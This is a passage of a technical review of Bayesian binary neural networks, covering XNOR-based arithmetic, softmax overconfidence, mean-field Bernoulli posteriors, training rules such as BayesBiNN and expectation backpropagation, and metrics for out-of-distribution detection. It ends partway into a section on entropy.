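# Bayesian binary neural networks: epistemic uncertainty, reliability monitoring and out-of-distribution detection

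## Binary networks, distributions over weights, and unfamiliar inputs

In a binary neural network, the weights, and often the activations (the signals its units pass on), can only be −1 or +1. One-bit weights make a network small and efficient enough to run on sensors, microcontrollers and other low-power devices. A Bayesian binary network stores, for each weight, the probability that it is +1. A device can draw many complete binary networks from these probabilities, run the same input through all of them and compare the answers. Disagreement among the answers suggests that the training data did not determine the right answer for that input. Researchers use "BNN" for both binary neural networks and Bayesian neural networks.

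Binary networks with distributions over their weights are of interest mainly for devices that run all the time. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cottart, Ballet and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that must classify continuously with limited energy, adapt as sensors age and users change, and flag unreliable predictions. The inputs to flag include out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source or class that the training data did not cover. Whether the stored probabilities are worth having depends on how they can be trained, what disagreement among the drawn networks adds to the confidence of a single network, and how well that disagreement identifies OOD inputs.

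### One-bit weights and activations

A unit in an ordinary network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In *Binarized Neural Networks*, Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016) made both the weights and the activations binary. Their units apply the sign function, which returns +1 for a sum of zero or more and −1 otherwise. Each weight takes one bit instead of 32, which cuts both memory use and the number of memory accesses by a factor of 32. Fewer accesses save a good deal of energy. According to figures the paper cites for an older generation of chips, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules, while fetching 64 bits from main memory uses 1,300 to 2,600.

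The arithmetic gets simpler too. Write −1 as the bit 0 and +1 as the bit 1. The product of two signs is +1 exactly when the two bits agree, and the logic operation XNOR tests for agreement. The weighted sum over n inputs then follows from an identity that *Zeros can be Informative* (2026) gives in this form:

a · w = 2 · popcount(a′ XNOR w′) − n

Here a′ and w′ are the bit versions of the activations and weights, and popcount is the number of 1s. For example, activations (+1, −1, +1, +1) and weights (+1, −1, −1, +1) become 1011 and 1001. XNOR gives 1101, so the popcount is 3 and the result is 2 · 3 − 4 = 2. Multiplying the signs in pairs and adding the products also gives 2. A 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up about 200 logic blocks on a reconfigurable chip, compared with one for an XNOR gate. Courbariaux and colleagues ran their digit classifier on a graphics processor seven times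 faster with the bitwise code than with an unoptimised ordinary routine, at the same accuracy. The bitwise code was 3.4 times faster than Nvidia's optimised library on a large matrix multiplication.

For a whole network, the factor of 32 is an upper bound. Designers typically keep the weights of the first and last layers at higher precision, according to *ChewBaccaNN* (2020), because binarising them hurts performance and these layers account for little of the computation. The first layer also receives 8-bit pixels rather than signs. Courbariaux and colleagues handle this by splitting each pixel into its eight bits, running the XNOR sum on each, and adding the results weighted by the corresponding powers of two.

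Binary weights are harder to train because gradient descent changes each weight by small amounts, and a sign can only flip. The derivative of the sign function is also zero almost everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation gives no useful gradient. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which keeps a hidden real number for each weight and takes its sign to get the binary weight. It computes the gradient at the binary weights and applies it to the hidden numbers as if the sign function were not there. Suppose a hidden number is 0.04, the gradient is 0.3 and the step size is 0.1. One step brings the hidden number to 0.01, and the binary weight is still +1. If the next batch gives the same gradient, the hidden number falls to −0.02 and the weight flips to −1. The hidden number thus accumulates small updates that a single bit could not store. Courbariaux and colleagues also clip the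 hidden numbers to the range from −1 to +1, since otherwise they would grow very large with no effect on the sign.

Binary networks need less computation at inference, but *Stochastic Computing for Hardware Implementation of Binarized Neural Networks* (2019) points out that training them still requires real-valued weights and arithmetic, and is no easier than training a conventional network. In *Training Binary Neural Networks using the Bayesian Learning Rule*, Meng, Bachmann and Khan (2020) report that networks trained with the straight-through estimator reached 93.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against 93.90% at full precision. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap widened to 72.89% against 74.83%. They write that it is unknown in general why a gradient taken at the binary weights works so well for updating the hidden real-valued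 ones. Their own training rule treats each hidden weight as the parameter of a probability distribution.

### Confidence far from the training data

The last layer of a binary neural network classifier normally omits the sign function, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers turn the scores z into probabilities with the softmax, which gives class k the value exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The largest of these values is the network's confidence.

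A small example shows how little softmax confidence depends on whether the input is familiar. Suppose a binary network with eight hidden units and three classes receives random noise. Each hidden unit still returns −1 or +1, because the sign function has no other output. If the resulting pattern agrees with the weights of class A in six places, class B in four and class C in three, the identity above gives scores of 4, 0 and −2. The softmax then gives class A a confidence of 0.98, although no step of the calculation compared the input with the training data. Such a match is not unusual, since a random pattern of eight signs agrees with any given row of weights in six or more places about 14% of the time.

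In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network highly confident in its prediction. The units of such a network return zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, inside each. As the input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, where the lead of the top class over the others grows in proportion to the multiplier. The softmax exponentiates that lead, so the confidence tends to 1. Dividing all scores by a constant "temperature", a common correction for overconfidence, only delays this.

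The theorem covers networks with binary weights and ReLU activations. It does not cover binary activations, which limit how large the scores can get, though the eight-unit case shows that this limit gives little protection. The theorem also does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, so the evidence for images is experimental. A CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained in the normal way had a mean confidence of 0.95 on test photographs of its own classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on noise.

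Any case for the Bayesian approach has to consider that single networks can also be made less confident on some unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues retrained a network to give low confidence on noise images and on the nearby images where it was most confident. Its mean confidence on house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the output and proves that this class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves far from the training data.

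The softmax output of a single network does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with a coin and a word. Before a coin toss, heads and tails are equally likely, and this uncertainty is aleatoric because no amount of study will reduce it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but this uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, which a dictionary could supply. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. The probability is one half in both cases, so to tell them apart, a classifier needs some record of how firmly the data fixed its weights.

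### A probability for each sign

Bayes' rule supplies such a record. Let w stand for one complete setting of all the weights and D for the training data. Then

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) is the probability of a weight setting w before any data are seen. In Meng and colleagues' work, each sign has a prior probability of one half. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well a network with those weights predicts the training labels. Combining the prior and the likelihood gives the posterior, p(w | D). Settings that fit the data well get a large share of the posterior probability, and when many different settings fit equally well, the posterior stays spread over all of them.

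The obstacle is p(D), the sum of p(D | w) · p(w) over every possible setting of the weights. A network with W binary weights has 2^W settings, and each term requires a pass through the training data. Ten weights have 1,024 settings and a hundred have about 10^30. Katti, Ruah and colleagues (2024) use a model with 14 million parameters in *Bayes2IMC*, a chip design for Bayesian binary networks. The number of settings for that model has more than four million digits. Storing the posterior as a table would be just as infeasible, since it needs one entry per setting.

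The standard way out is to approximate the posterior by something much simpler, a separate coin for each weight. If p_j is the probability that weight j is +1, the mean-field Bernoulli posterior is the product

q(w) = ∏ p_j^((1+w_j)/2) · (1 − p_j)^((1−w_j)/2)

Each factor equals p_j when the weight is +1 and 1 − p_j when it is −1, so specifying the distribution takes W numbers instead of 2^W. "Bernoulli" describes a random variable with two possible values, and "mean-field" means that the weights are independent of one another.

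Treating the weights as independent ignores correlations in the exact posterior. If a hidden unit applies a plain sign function, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged, except when the unit's input is exactly zero. With a prior that favours neither sign, the exact posterior gives both versions equal probability, so these weights have to flip together. An approximation with independent weights must either concentrate on one version or keep the probabilities near one half, in which case many of the sampled networks mix the two versions and fit the data badly. Its spread therefore only roughly approximates that of the true posterior.

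In practice, programs store the natural parameter λ = ½ log(p/(1 − p)) instead of p, because λ can take any real value and so suits gradient methods. Inverting the formula gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)). The mean of the weight is 2p − 1 = tanh λ. The weight is always +1 or −1, so its square is 1 and its variance is 1 − tanh² λ. Half the variance is the probability that two independent draws of the weight have opposite signs.

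| λ | Probability of +1 | Mean | Variance | Chance that two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Negative values mirror these, so at λ = −1 the probability of +1 is 0.12. At λ = 3, the weight is already close to fixed. If training pushes most weights past that point, the sampled networks become nearly identical, a failure known as posterior saturation.

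A network with normally distributed weights needs two numbers per weight, a mean and a spread, while a Bayesian binary network needs only one, λ, as Katti and colleagues note. But λ is a real number, and at 32 bits it takes as much memory as a weight in an ordinary network. The 32-fold memory saving from binary weights applies instead to each network drawn from the posterior, or to a device that keeps only the sign of every λ. Those signs define the single most probable network, and Meng and colleagues call its predictions the "mode".

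To use the whole posterior, a device draws K networks and averages their softmax outputs:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/K) · Σ p(y | x, w_k)

Drawing a weight takes one random number and one comparison with p. Suppose three drawn networks give class A probabilities of 0.98, 0.04 and 0.90. They disagree, each with high confidence, but their average is 0.64, the same as if all three had given 0.64. The usual measures of epistemic uncertainty therefore use the individual outputs as well as the average. Katti and colleagues write that the drawn networks should "ideally" disagree on OOD inputs. Bayes' rule does not guarantee this, especially when the posterior is approximate, so experiments are needed to measure how often it happens. Each input requires K passes through the network, which Cottart and colleagues consider acceptable because each pass uses bitwise arithmetic, which takes little computation.

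### Measuring detection and calibration

OOD detection means deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers usually test it by training a classifier on one dataset, then scoring test images from that dataset mixed with images from another. The score, which should be higher for the unfamiliar images, can be one minus the confidence or a measure of disagreement. Results are commonly summarized by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect separation. If two familiar images score 0.1 and 0.4 and two OOD images score 0.3 and 0.9, the OOD image has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

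Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a network can be badly overconfident and still do well on it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%, but the AUROC was 0.90 because real digits mostly scored higher.

A detector with a respectable AUROC can also miss most OOD inputs. In Hein and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network, confidence separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. AUROC does not reflect how rare OOD inputs are, and that rarity matters a great deal on a device that receives one OOD image in ten thousand.

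Calibration is a separate property. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, about 80% are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. To calculate expected calibration error, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, and another holds the remaining 40, with an average confidence and accuracy of 0.65, the error is 0.6 · 0.10 + 0.4 · 0 = 0.06. Katti and colleagues describe it as a measure of calibration on in-distribution data. An image that belongs to none of the classes has no correct label to count.

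Good calibration on familiar data therefore does not imply good OOD detection. For example, temperature scaling divides a network's scores by a constant. With two classes, this can change every confidence value and remove much of the calibration error, but it keeps the inputs in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC of the confidence score does not change. Hein and colleagues go further, stating that methods that improve calibration on familiar data, including averaging over several networks, cannot be used for OOD detection.

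Averaging over several networks can detect unfamiliar inputs better than a single network's softmax score. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects AUROC figures from earlier papers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, a single network's softmax scored 0.881 and an ensemble scored 0.914. The gap was larger, 0.840 against 0.977, with an unconventional training set called Dirty-MNIST as the familiar data and pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar. More often, modifications of the softmax baseline gained one to five percentage points. Any gain from a Bayesian binary network will usually have to be shown within that range, and a comparison can show it only if it includes the softmax score of a single network.

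## Theory: how a distribution over binary weights is trained

A mean-field Bernoulli posterior has one natural parameter λ per weight, which training must set. Meng and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem and derive a training rule, BayesBiNN, that closely resembles the usual methods for training a single binary network. Other methods apply Bayes' rule to the probabilities directly, replace random weights with random sums, or keep the signs fixed and switch off parts of the network at random. All these methods approximate the exact posterior, and the approximations affect how much the sampled networks' predictions can differ.

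### The variational objective

Meng and colleagues look for the distribution q(w) that minimises

E_q[Σ ℓ(y_i, f_w(x_i))] + KL(q ‖ p)

Here f_w(x_i) is the output of a network with weights w for the training input x_i. The loss ℓ is usually the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct label y_i. The first term is the total training loss, averaged over networks drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the prior p, which is the average of log(q(w)/p(w)) over networks drawn from q. It is zero when q equals the prior and positive otherwise.

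If q is unrestricted, the exact posterior minimizes this loss. If q must be a product of independent Bernoulli distributions, one per weight, the minimizer is the product with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Statisticians call this approach variational inference.

Averaging over q also makes the problem continuous. For example, if the total training loss is 1 when a single weight is +1 and 3 when it is −1, the expected loss is 2 − μ, where μ = 2p − 1 is the mean of the weight. This is a straight line with slope −1, although the loss itself has only two values. For a prior of one half, the slope of the KL term with respect to μ is λ, so the two slopes cancel at λ = 1, where the probability of +1 is 0.88. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the odds of +1 are exp(−1)/exp(−3) = e², and λ is half the logarithm of the odds, which is 1.

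Cottart and colleagues give the KL term for one weight in closed form:

KL = (λ − λ0) · tanh λ − log(cosh λ / cosh λ0)

where λ0 is the natural parameter of the prior. For λ0 = 0, the formula gives 0 at λ = 0, 0.33 at λ = 1 and 0.68 at λ = 3, and it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. Complete certainty about a weight therefore costs at most one bit. The loss term has no such ceiling and grows with the number of training examples, so on a large dataset the prior does little to prevent posterior saturation.

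### The Bayesian learning rule

In plain gradient descent on λ, the effect of a step on the distribution depends on the current value of λ. A step of 0.5 raises the probability of +1 from 0.50 to 0.73 at λ = 0, but only from 0.998 to 0.999 at λ = 3. Natural-gradient descent corrects for this by dividing the gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to a small change in its parameter. For a binary weight, the Fisher information equals the weight's variance, 1 − tanh² λ.

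The same expression is the derivative of μ = tanh λ with respect to λ. Dividing by it therefore converts a gradient with respect to λ into a gradient with respect to μ, and the KL term contributes just λ − λ0. A natural-gradient step of size α is then

λ ← (1 − α)λ − α(∇_μ E_q[Σ ℓ] − λ0)

Khan and Lin proposed the "Bayesian learning rule" in 2017 for a wider class of distributions, and Meng and colleagues applied it to binary weights. The rule uses the gradient with respect to μ to update λ, much as the straight-through estimator uses the gradient with respect to the binary weights to update the hidden weights.

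The rule stops changing λ when λ = λ0 − ∇_μ E_q[Σ ℓ], the prior value plus the evidence summed over all training examples. Suppose λ0 = 0 and the gradient for one weight averages −0.0001 per example, a slight preference for +1. Over 50,000 examples it adds up to −5, so λ settles at 5 and the probability of +1 is 0.99995. This certainty is correct if the examples are independent and the model is right. For photographs, Meng and colleagues also count each training image ten times, because they train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies. This treats the copies as separate evidence and, for the same average gradient, moves λ ten times further from zero.

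### Gradients for weights that can only flip

The remaining difficulty is computing the gradient of the expected loss with respect to μ. For a single weight, this gradient is exactly half the difference between the expected loss with the weight fixed at +1 and the expected loss with it fixed at −1. Computing it this way would take separate passes through the network for each of millions of weights.

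REINFORCE, a general method from 1992, needs only sampled networks and their losses. It estimates the gradient by multiplying a sampled network's loss by the gradient of the log-probability of its weights. Suppose a weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the loss is 10.0 at +1 and 10.2 at −1. The estimate is then +10.0 when the weight is drawn as +1 and −10.2 when it is drawn as −1. The average is −0.1, which is correct, but each estimate is about a hundred times too large in magnitude, and half of them have the wrong sign. In a real network, the other weights also change between draws, which adds more noise.

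Meng and colleagues reject REINFORCE because of this variance and because it does not use the gradient that backpropagation computes on a batch of examples. They need that gradient to show that their algorithm resembles existing optimisers, so their choice of estimator depends partly on the kind of algorithm they wanted to obtain.

They use the Gumbel-softmax relaxation instead. For each weight, it draws a number ε uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

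δ = ½ log(ε/(1 − ε))

w = tanh((λ + δ)/τ)

The noise δ is distributed so that λ + δ is positive with exactly the probability that the weight should be +1. At λ = 0.5, the sum is positive whenever ε exceeds 0.27, which happens 73% of the time. Taking the sign of λ + δ would give an exact sample, but the sign function has no useful derivative. The relaxation replaces it with a hyperbolic tangent, which backpropagation can differentiate and whose steepness depends on the temperature τ. The resulting weight lies strictly between −1 and +1.

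The drawback is that the gradient is computed for a network with slightly non-binary weights. *Probabilistic Binary Neural Networks* (Peters and Welling, 2018) describes such gradients as biased but low in variance.

Applying the chain rule, Meng and colleagues approximate the gradient of the expected loss as s ⊙ g, where ⊙ means multiplication weight by weight. The vector g is the ordinary backpropagation gradient at the relaxed weights, averaged over a batch. The scale s for each weight is

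s = N(1 − w²) / (τ(1 − tanh² λ))

The factor N, the number of training examples, scales the batch average up to the whole dataset. The factor (1 − w²)/τ is the derivative of the hyperbolic tangent with respect to λ, and the remaining factor converts it into a derivative with respect to μ. The full update is

λ ← (1 − α)λ − α(s ⊙ g − λ0)

Consider one step for a single weight with λ = 0.5, ε = 0.7, τ = 1, N = 1, g = −2, α = 0.1 and λ0 = 0.

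- The noise is δ = ½ log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.42.
- The relaxed weight is w = tanh(0.92) ≈ 0.73.
- The scale is s = (1 − 0.73²)/(1 − tanh² 0.5) ≈ 0.47/0.79 ≈ 0.60.
- The new parameter is 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 0.60 · (−2) ≈ 0.57.

The probability of +1 rises from 0.73 to 0.76. With the opposite gradient, g = +2, λ would fall to 0.33 and the probability to 0.66. With no gradient, λ would shrink to 0.45, because the prior moves the probability back towards 0.5, which is complete uncertainty.

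Repeated steps with no gradient bring λ back towards zero, so a network can become uncertain about a weight that never affected its output during training, such as one attached to a pixel that is zero in every training image. If an unfamiliar image has a bright pixel there, the sampled networks will give it weights of different signs.

### From BayesBiNN to the straight-through estimator and Bop

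The relaxed weight approaches +1 or −1 as the temperature falls. In the worked example it is 0.73 at τ = 1, 0.95 at τ = 0.5 and practically 1 at τ = 0.1. When the temperature approaches zero and the noise δ is zero, the weight is the sign of λ, as in the straight-through estimator, with λ replacing the hidden real number. Meng and colleagues present this as a justification of the estimator. They argue that the hidden number expresses confidence in a sign, and that gradient descent on it is legitimate because the underlying objective is continuous.

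BayesBiNN justifies how the straight-through estimator forms binary weights better than it justifies the estimator's update. The straight-through estimator subtracts αg from the hidden number, while BayesBiNN subtracts αs ⊙ g and also shrinks λ. No single temperature makes both the weights and the update match. With δ = 0 and τ = 1, the scale s equals N for every weight, but the weights are then tanh λ and not binary. With δ = 0 and τ close to zero, the weights are binary, but s is practically zero unless λ is also close to zero.

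A closer relative of the update is Bop, short for binary optimiser, which Helwegen and colleagues published in 2019. As Meng and colleagues describe it, Bop keeps a moving average m of past gradients for each weight:

m ← (1 − α)m − αg

Bop flips a weight when the average m exceeds a threshold in magnitude and has the opposite sign to the weight. With λ0 = 0, BayesBiNN's update has the same form except for the factor s. Helwegen and colleagues argued that hidden real-valued weights do not really exist, and that the magnitude of the stored number is better seen as inertia against flipping. In BayesBiNN, a large |λ| also makes a flip unlikely, because the opposite sign is then improbable. However, Bop keeps the current sign until the average crosses the threshold, whereas BayesBiNN draws a new value at every step.

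### The temperatures in the experiments

The derivation does not fix the temperature τ. Meng and colleagues set it to 1 for two toy problems, 10⁻² for a sequence of digit tasks, 10⁻⁸ for CIFAR-100, and 10⁻¹⁰ for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Bai, Song and Cheng, 2020) applies the same relaxation to choosing which weights to keep in a sparse network, and states that practitioners usually choose a temperature of at least 0.5 for numerical stability.

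Accuracy on MNIST depended strongly on this choice:

| Temperature τ | Test accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 90.40% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 93.67% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 98.01% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 98.82% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 98.86% |
| 10⁻¹² | 98.84% |

Most of this improvement must come from the scale s. Temperature affects the calculation only through s and through how close the relaxed weights are to binary. The weights cannot explain much of the improvement, because at τ = 10⁻³ a relaxed weight differs from the nearer of −1 and +1 by more than 0.01 in at most 0.3% of draws.

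At τ = 10⁻¹⁰, the numerator of s, 1 − w², is vanishingly small unless λ + δ lies within a few billionths of zero, which happens for at most a few weights in a billion at any step. For those few, s is enormous. The MNIST network has about ten million weights, so if a program evaluated the formula exactly, most steps would give no weight a useful gradient. The networks still trained well, so some numerical safeguard in the program presumably kept s away from zero. In that case, the rule that produced the accuracies was not quite the rule in the derivation.

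A low temperature brings the relaxed weights closer to exact samples from q, which is consistent with a Bayesian treatment, but it also makes the gradient a poor estimate of how the expected loss depends on μ. There is then no good reason to believe that the final λ values minimise the variational objective or describe an approximate posterior.

The starting values are also far from the prior. In the image experiments, Meng and colleagues set each λ at random to +10 or −10, which gives the less likely sign a probability of about two in a billion. Two networks drawn from the MNIST model at the start would usually agree in all ten million weights. Training is long enough to undo this. At the initial step size of 10⁻⁴, the λ of a weight with no gradient falls from 10 to 1 in about 23,000 steps. That is roughly 43 passes through the training data, and training runs for up to 500.

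On the image benchmarks, averaging over sampled networks changed test accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points compared with using the single most probable network, as one would expect if the trained distributions had so little spread that the samples hardly differed. The plots showing uncertainty growing away from the training data come from toy problems, with small networks and τ = 1. The evidence for accuracy and the evidence for sensible uncertainty therefore come from very different settings of the same rule.

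Cottart and colleagues also use the relaxation in BiMU, their training rule for long data streams, and average the gradient over several draws of the weights.

### Expectation backpropagation

Soudry and colleagues took another route in 2014 with expectation backpropagation, which computes no gradient of a loss. *Training Binary Multilayer Neural Networks for Image Classification using Expectation Backpropagation* (2015) sets out the version for binary weights. The method starts from Bayes' rule for one new training example. Since the exact update is infeasible, expectation backpropagation revises the probability of each weight separately:

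new odds of +1 = old odds · P(y | x, w_j = +1) / P(y | x, w_j = −1)

Each example adds ½ log(p₊/p₋) to the weight's natural parameter λ, where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities the network gives the correct label with the weight at +1 and at −1. This update has no learning rate to tune. If p₊ is 0.60 and p₋ is 0.55, λ rises by ½ log(0.60/0.55) ≈ 0.04.

The two probabilities in the ratio are averages over all the other weights, and expectation backpropagation approximates them with normal distributions. A unit's input is a sum of many independent random terms, so it is roughly normal by the central limit theorem. If h_j is the j-th incoming activation, the sum has mean Σ h_j · E[w_j] and variance Σ h_j² · Var[w_j].

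For example, suppose a unit has 100 binary inputs and each weight has a 60% chance of matching the sign of its input. Each product of weight and input has mean 0.2 and variance 0.96, so the sum has mean 20 and standard deviation 9.8. The normal approximation gives a probability of 0.979 that the unit returns +1, and the exact value is 0.983.

A forward pass propagates these means and variances through the network and computes the probability of the correct label. A backward pass then computes how that probability depends on the sign of each weight. The approximation assumes that each unit has many inputs and that the weights are independent.

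It is unclear why treating the weights as independent works in deep networks. *Deep learning via message passing algorithms based on belief propagation* (2021) notes that independence cannot hold among the weights of a multi-layer network. It tentatively suggests that training finds regions where many neighbouring weight settings all fit the data well. In such a region, flipping the signs of a few weights independently barely worsens the fit, so a product of independent distributions, one per weight, describes the region adequately. In the paper's experiments, expectation backpropagation had numerical problems with moderate and large batches, so the tests had to use batches of ten examples.

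### Random sums instead of random weights

The normal approximation can also make gradient training easier, as Shayer, Levi and Fetaya show in *Learning Discrete Weights Using the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2017). They describe expectation backpropagation as the closest conceptual relative of their method. Wang and Manning had used the same approximation in 2013 to speed up training with dropout.

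In Shayer and colleagues' method, each weight has a real-valued parameter, equivalent to λ up to a constant factor, that determines the probabilities of its two values. Training computes the mean m and standard deviation v of each unit's input and samples the input as m + v · ε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, so it never has to sample the weights. In the example with 100 inputs, ε = −0.5 gives 20 − 4.9 = 15.1. Both m and v are smooth functions of the probabilities, so ordinary backpropagation works without relaxing the weights. The activations remain at full precision.

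Peters and Welling extended the method to binary activations. The sign of a normally distributed input is random, and the normal distribution function gives the probability of +1, which is 0.979 in the example. This probability varies smoothly with m and v, so training avoids the straight-through estimator. A Gumbel-softmax draw then turns the probability into a nearly binary activation. This relaxation applies to the activations, and a fully connected network has far fewer activations than weights.

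Normalisation and max pooling also need changes, because they have to come before the sign function and therefore act on distributions. To normalise a layer's inputs, Peters and Welling compute the expected mean and variance over all of them. Max pooling ordinarily keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, but they draw one value from each distribution and keep the distribution with the largest draw.

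Their starting values are much less extreme than BayesBiNN's. They first train a full-precision network, then set the mean of each binary weight to the rescaled real weight and clip the probabilities to between 0.05 and 0.95. A probability of 0.95 corresponds to λ = 1.47, and two draws of such a weight differ 9.5% of the time. They explain that they start from a trained network because a weight has to pass through a region of high variance to change its preferred sign, which can slow training considerably.

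For prediction, Peters and Welling use either the most probable network or 2, 5 or 16 sampled ones, all of which run as ordinary binary networks. They combine the outputs by adding log-probabilities, whereas BayesBiNN averages the probabilities. Sampling shifts the statistics that each layer uses for normalisation, so every sampled network needs them re-estimated from a small amount of training data. Peters and Welling found that as few as five batches were enough, but a device that draws new networks for each input could not easily re-estimate the statistics.

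Both methods draw each unit's input separately for each image, an approximation that affects only training. A real binary network uses the same weights for every image, so one badly sampled weight causes correlated errors across images, which separate draws ignore.

It is also unclear whether the result is a posterior. Peters and Welling interpret their distribution as a variational approximation under a uniform prior. Meng and colleagues classify both methods as "variational optimisation", which minimises the expected loss without a KL term. Under a uniform prior, the KL term is still present and rewards uncertainty. Without it, the expected loss is linear in the mean of each weight, as in the example with losses 1 and 3, so it always has a minimum at which every probability is 0 or 1. Any spread left after such training comes from stopping early or from some other penalty, and does not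 measure how little the data determined the weights.

### Dropout masks

Dropout is a much simpler source of randomness. During training, it sets randomly chosen activations to zero, commonly to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time. It runs the same input through the network several times, zeroing a different random set of activations each time, and treats the outputs as if they came from sampled networks. In a binary network, this requires no probabilities for the signs, so a device stores one bit per weight and one dropout rate per layer. The hidden real numbers exist only during training.

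Zero is not a value that a one-bit code can represent, so the arithmetic needs a small extension. If M is a string of bits with 1 for each input the mask keeps, the sum becomes

2 · popcount((a′ XNOR w′) AND M) − popcount(M)

For the bit strings 1011 and 1001, XNOR gives 1101. A mask of 1110 leaves 1100, so the result is 2 · 2 − 3 = 1. Masks also need fewer random numbers than sampling every weight. For a fully connected layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, a Bayesian binary network draws about 4.2 million weights, while a mask on the inputs takes only 2,048 random bits.

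A masked binary network is limited as an approximate posterior because each weight is either its trained sign or zero, never the opposite sign. If the prior allows only −1 and +1, a distribution that includes zero has infinite KL divergence from the prior, so a masked network cannot minimize the variational objective. One can place a prior on the masks instead, but the uncertainty is then about which connections are active rather than their signs.

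When a pixel is always zero in training, the Bayesian learning rule gradually moves the probability that its weight is positive to one half. Under dropout, the weight keeps whatever sign training left it with, and a mask can only keep or remove the pixel's contribution. The dropout rate is normally the same for every weight in a layer, so the amount of randomness does not depend on how well the data constrain each weight.

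### Correlations between weights

| Method | Stored for each weight | Main approximation | Correlation between weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesBiNN | λ | Relaxed weights at temperature τ | None |
| Expectation backpropagation | Probability of +1 | Normal distribution for each unit's input | None |
| Shayer and colleagues | A real number that sets the probability | Randomly drawn unit inputs | None |
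| Peters and Welling | A real number that sets the probability | Randomly drawn unit inputs and relaxed activations | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One sign | Random masks in place of random signs | Weights behind one masked unit vanish together |

A distribution that treats the weights as independent either concentrates on one of several equally good solutions or mixes them, depending on the training method. Suppose two weights fit the training data perfectly when their signs are equal, and the loss is 5 when their signs differ. The exact posterior gives almost half its probability to each of (+1, +1) and (−1, −1), and each weight on its own is +1 with probability one half.

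The variational objective equals 2.5 when both probabilities are one half, because the signs then differ in half of all samples. It reaches a minimum of 1.37 when both weights have λ = 2.46. The best factorized distribution therefore concentrates on one of the two solutions, giving each weight a probability of 0.993 of having the sign it has in that solution. On an unfamiliar input whose label depends on the first weight alone, the exact posterior would be evenly split between the two labels, but networks sampled from the factorized distribution would nearly always agree.

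If both probabilities started at one half, expectation backpropagation would leave them unchanged, because the data are equally compatible with either sign of each weight. These probabilities are correct for each weight separately, but half of the networks drawn from them fit the data badly. Disagreement among the sampled networks would then partly reflect a poor approximation, even on familiar inputs.

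Dropout correlates weights, since masking a unit removes all the connections from it at once. But which weights vary together depends on the network's layout, not the training data, so masks would not reproduce the pattern in the two-weight example.

Storing a correlation for every pair of weights is impractical, because ten million weights form about 5 · 10¹³ pairs. Training several distributions from different starting points and pooling their samples takes less memory. In the example, one distribution might converge to (+1, +1) and another to (−1, −1), and the pooled samples would then include the missing disagreement. Memory and training time would grow in proportion to the number of distributions.

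Recent methods keep a separate distribution for each weight but improve other parts of the approximation. In *Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation*, Yao, McLaughlin and Altmann (2025) train networks whose units exchange brief pulses. Their method learns the marginal distribution of each parameter without gradients, handles both discrete and continuous weights, and averages over the uncertain outputs of the hidden layers. They report that it converges faster than gradient-based training, although convergence is not guaranteed. BiMU (2026) also keeps an independent distribution for each binary weight, but changes how quickly each λ moves and how strongly it returns to the prior.

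## Theory: what sampled networks reveal that a single network does not

The averaged prediction of K sampled networks has the same form as the output of one network. Any information the samples add beyond a single network's confidence must therefore come from how the K outputs differ from their average. Researchers usually measure this difference by comparing entropies.

### Entropy before and after averaging

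The entropy of a prediction p over C classes is

H(p) = −Σ p_c · log₂ p_c

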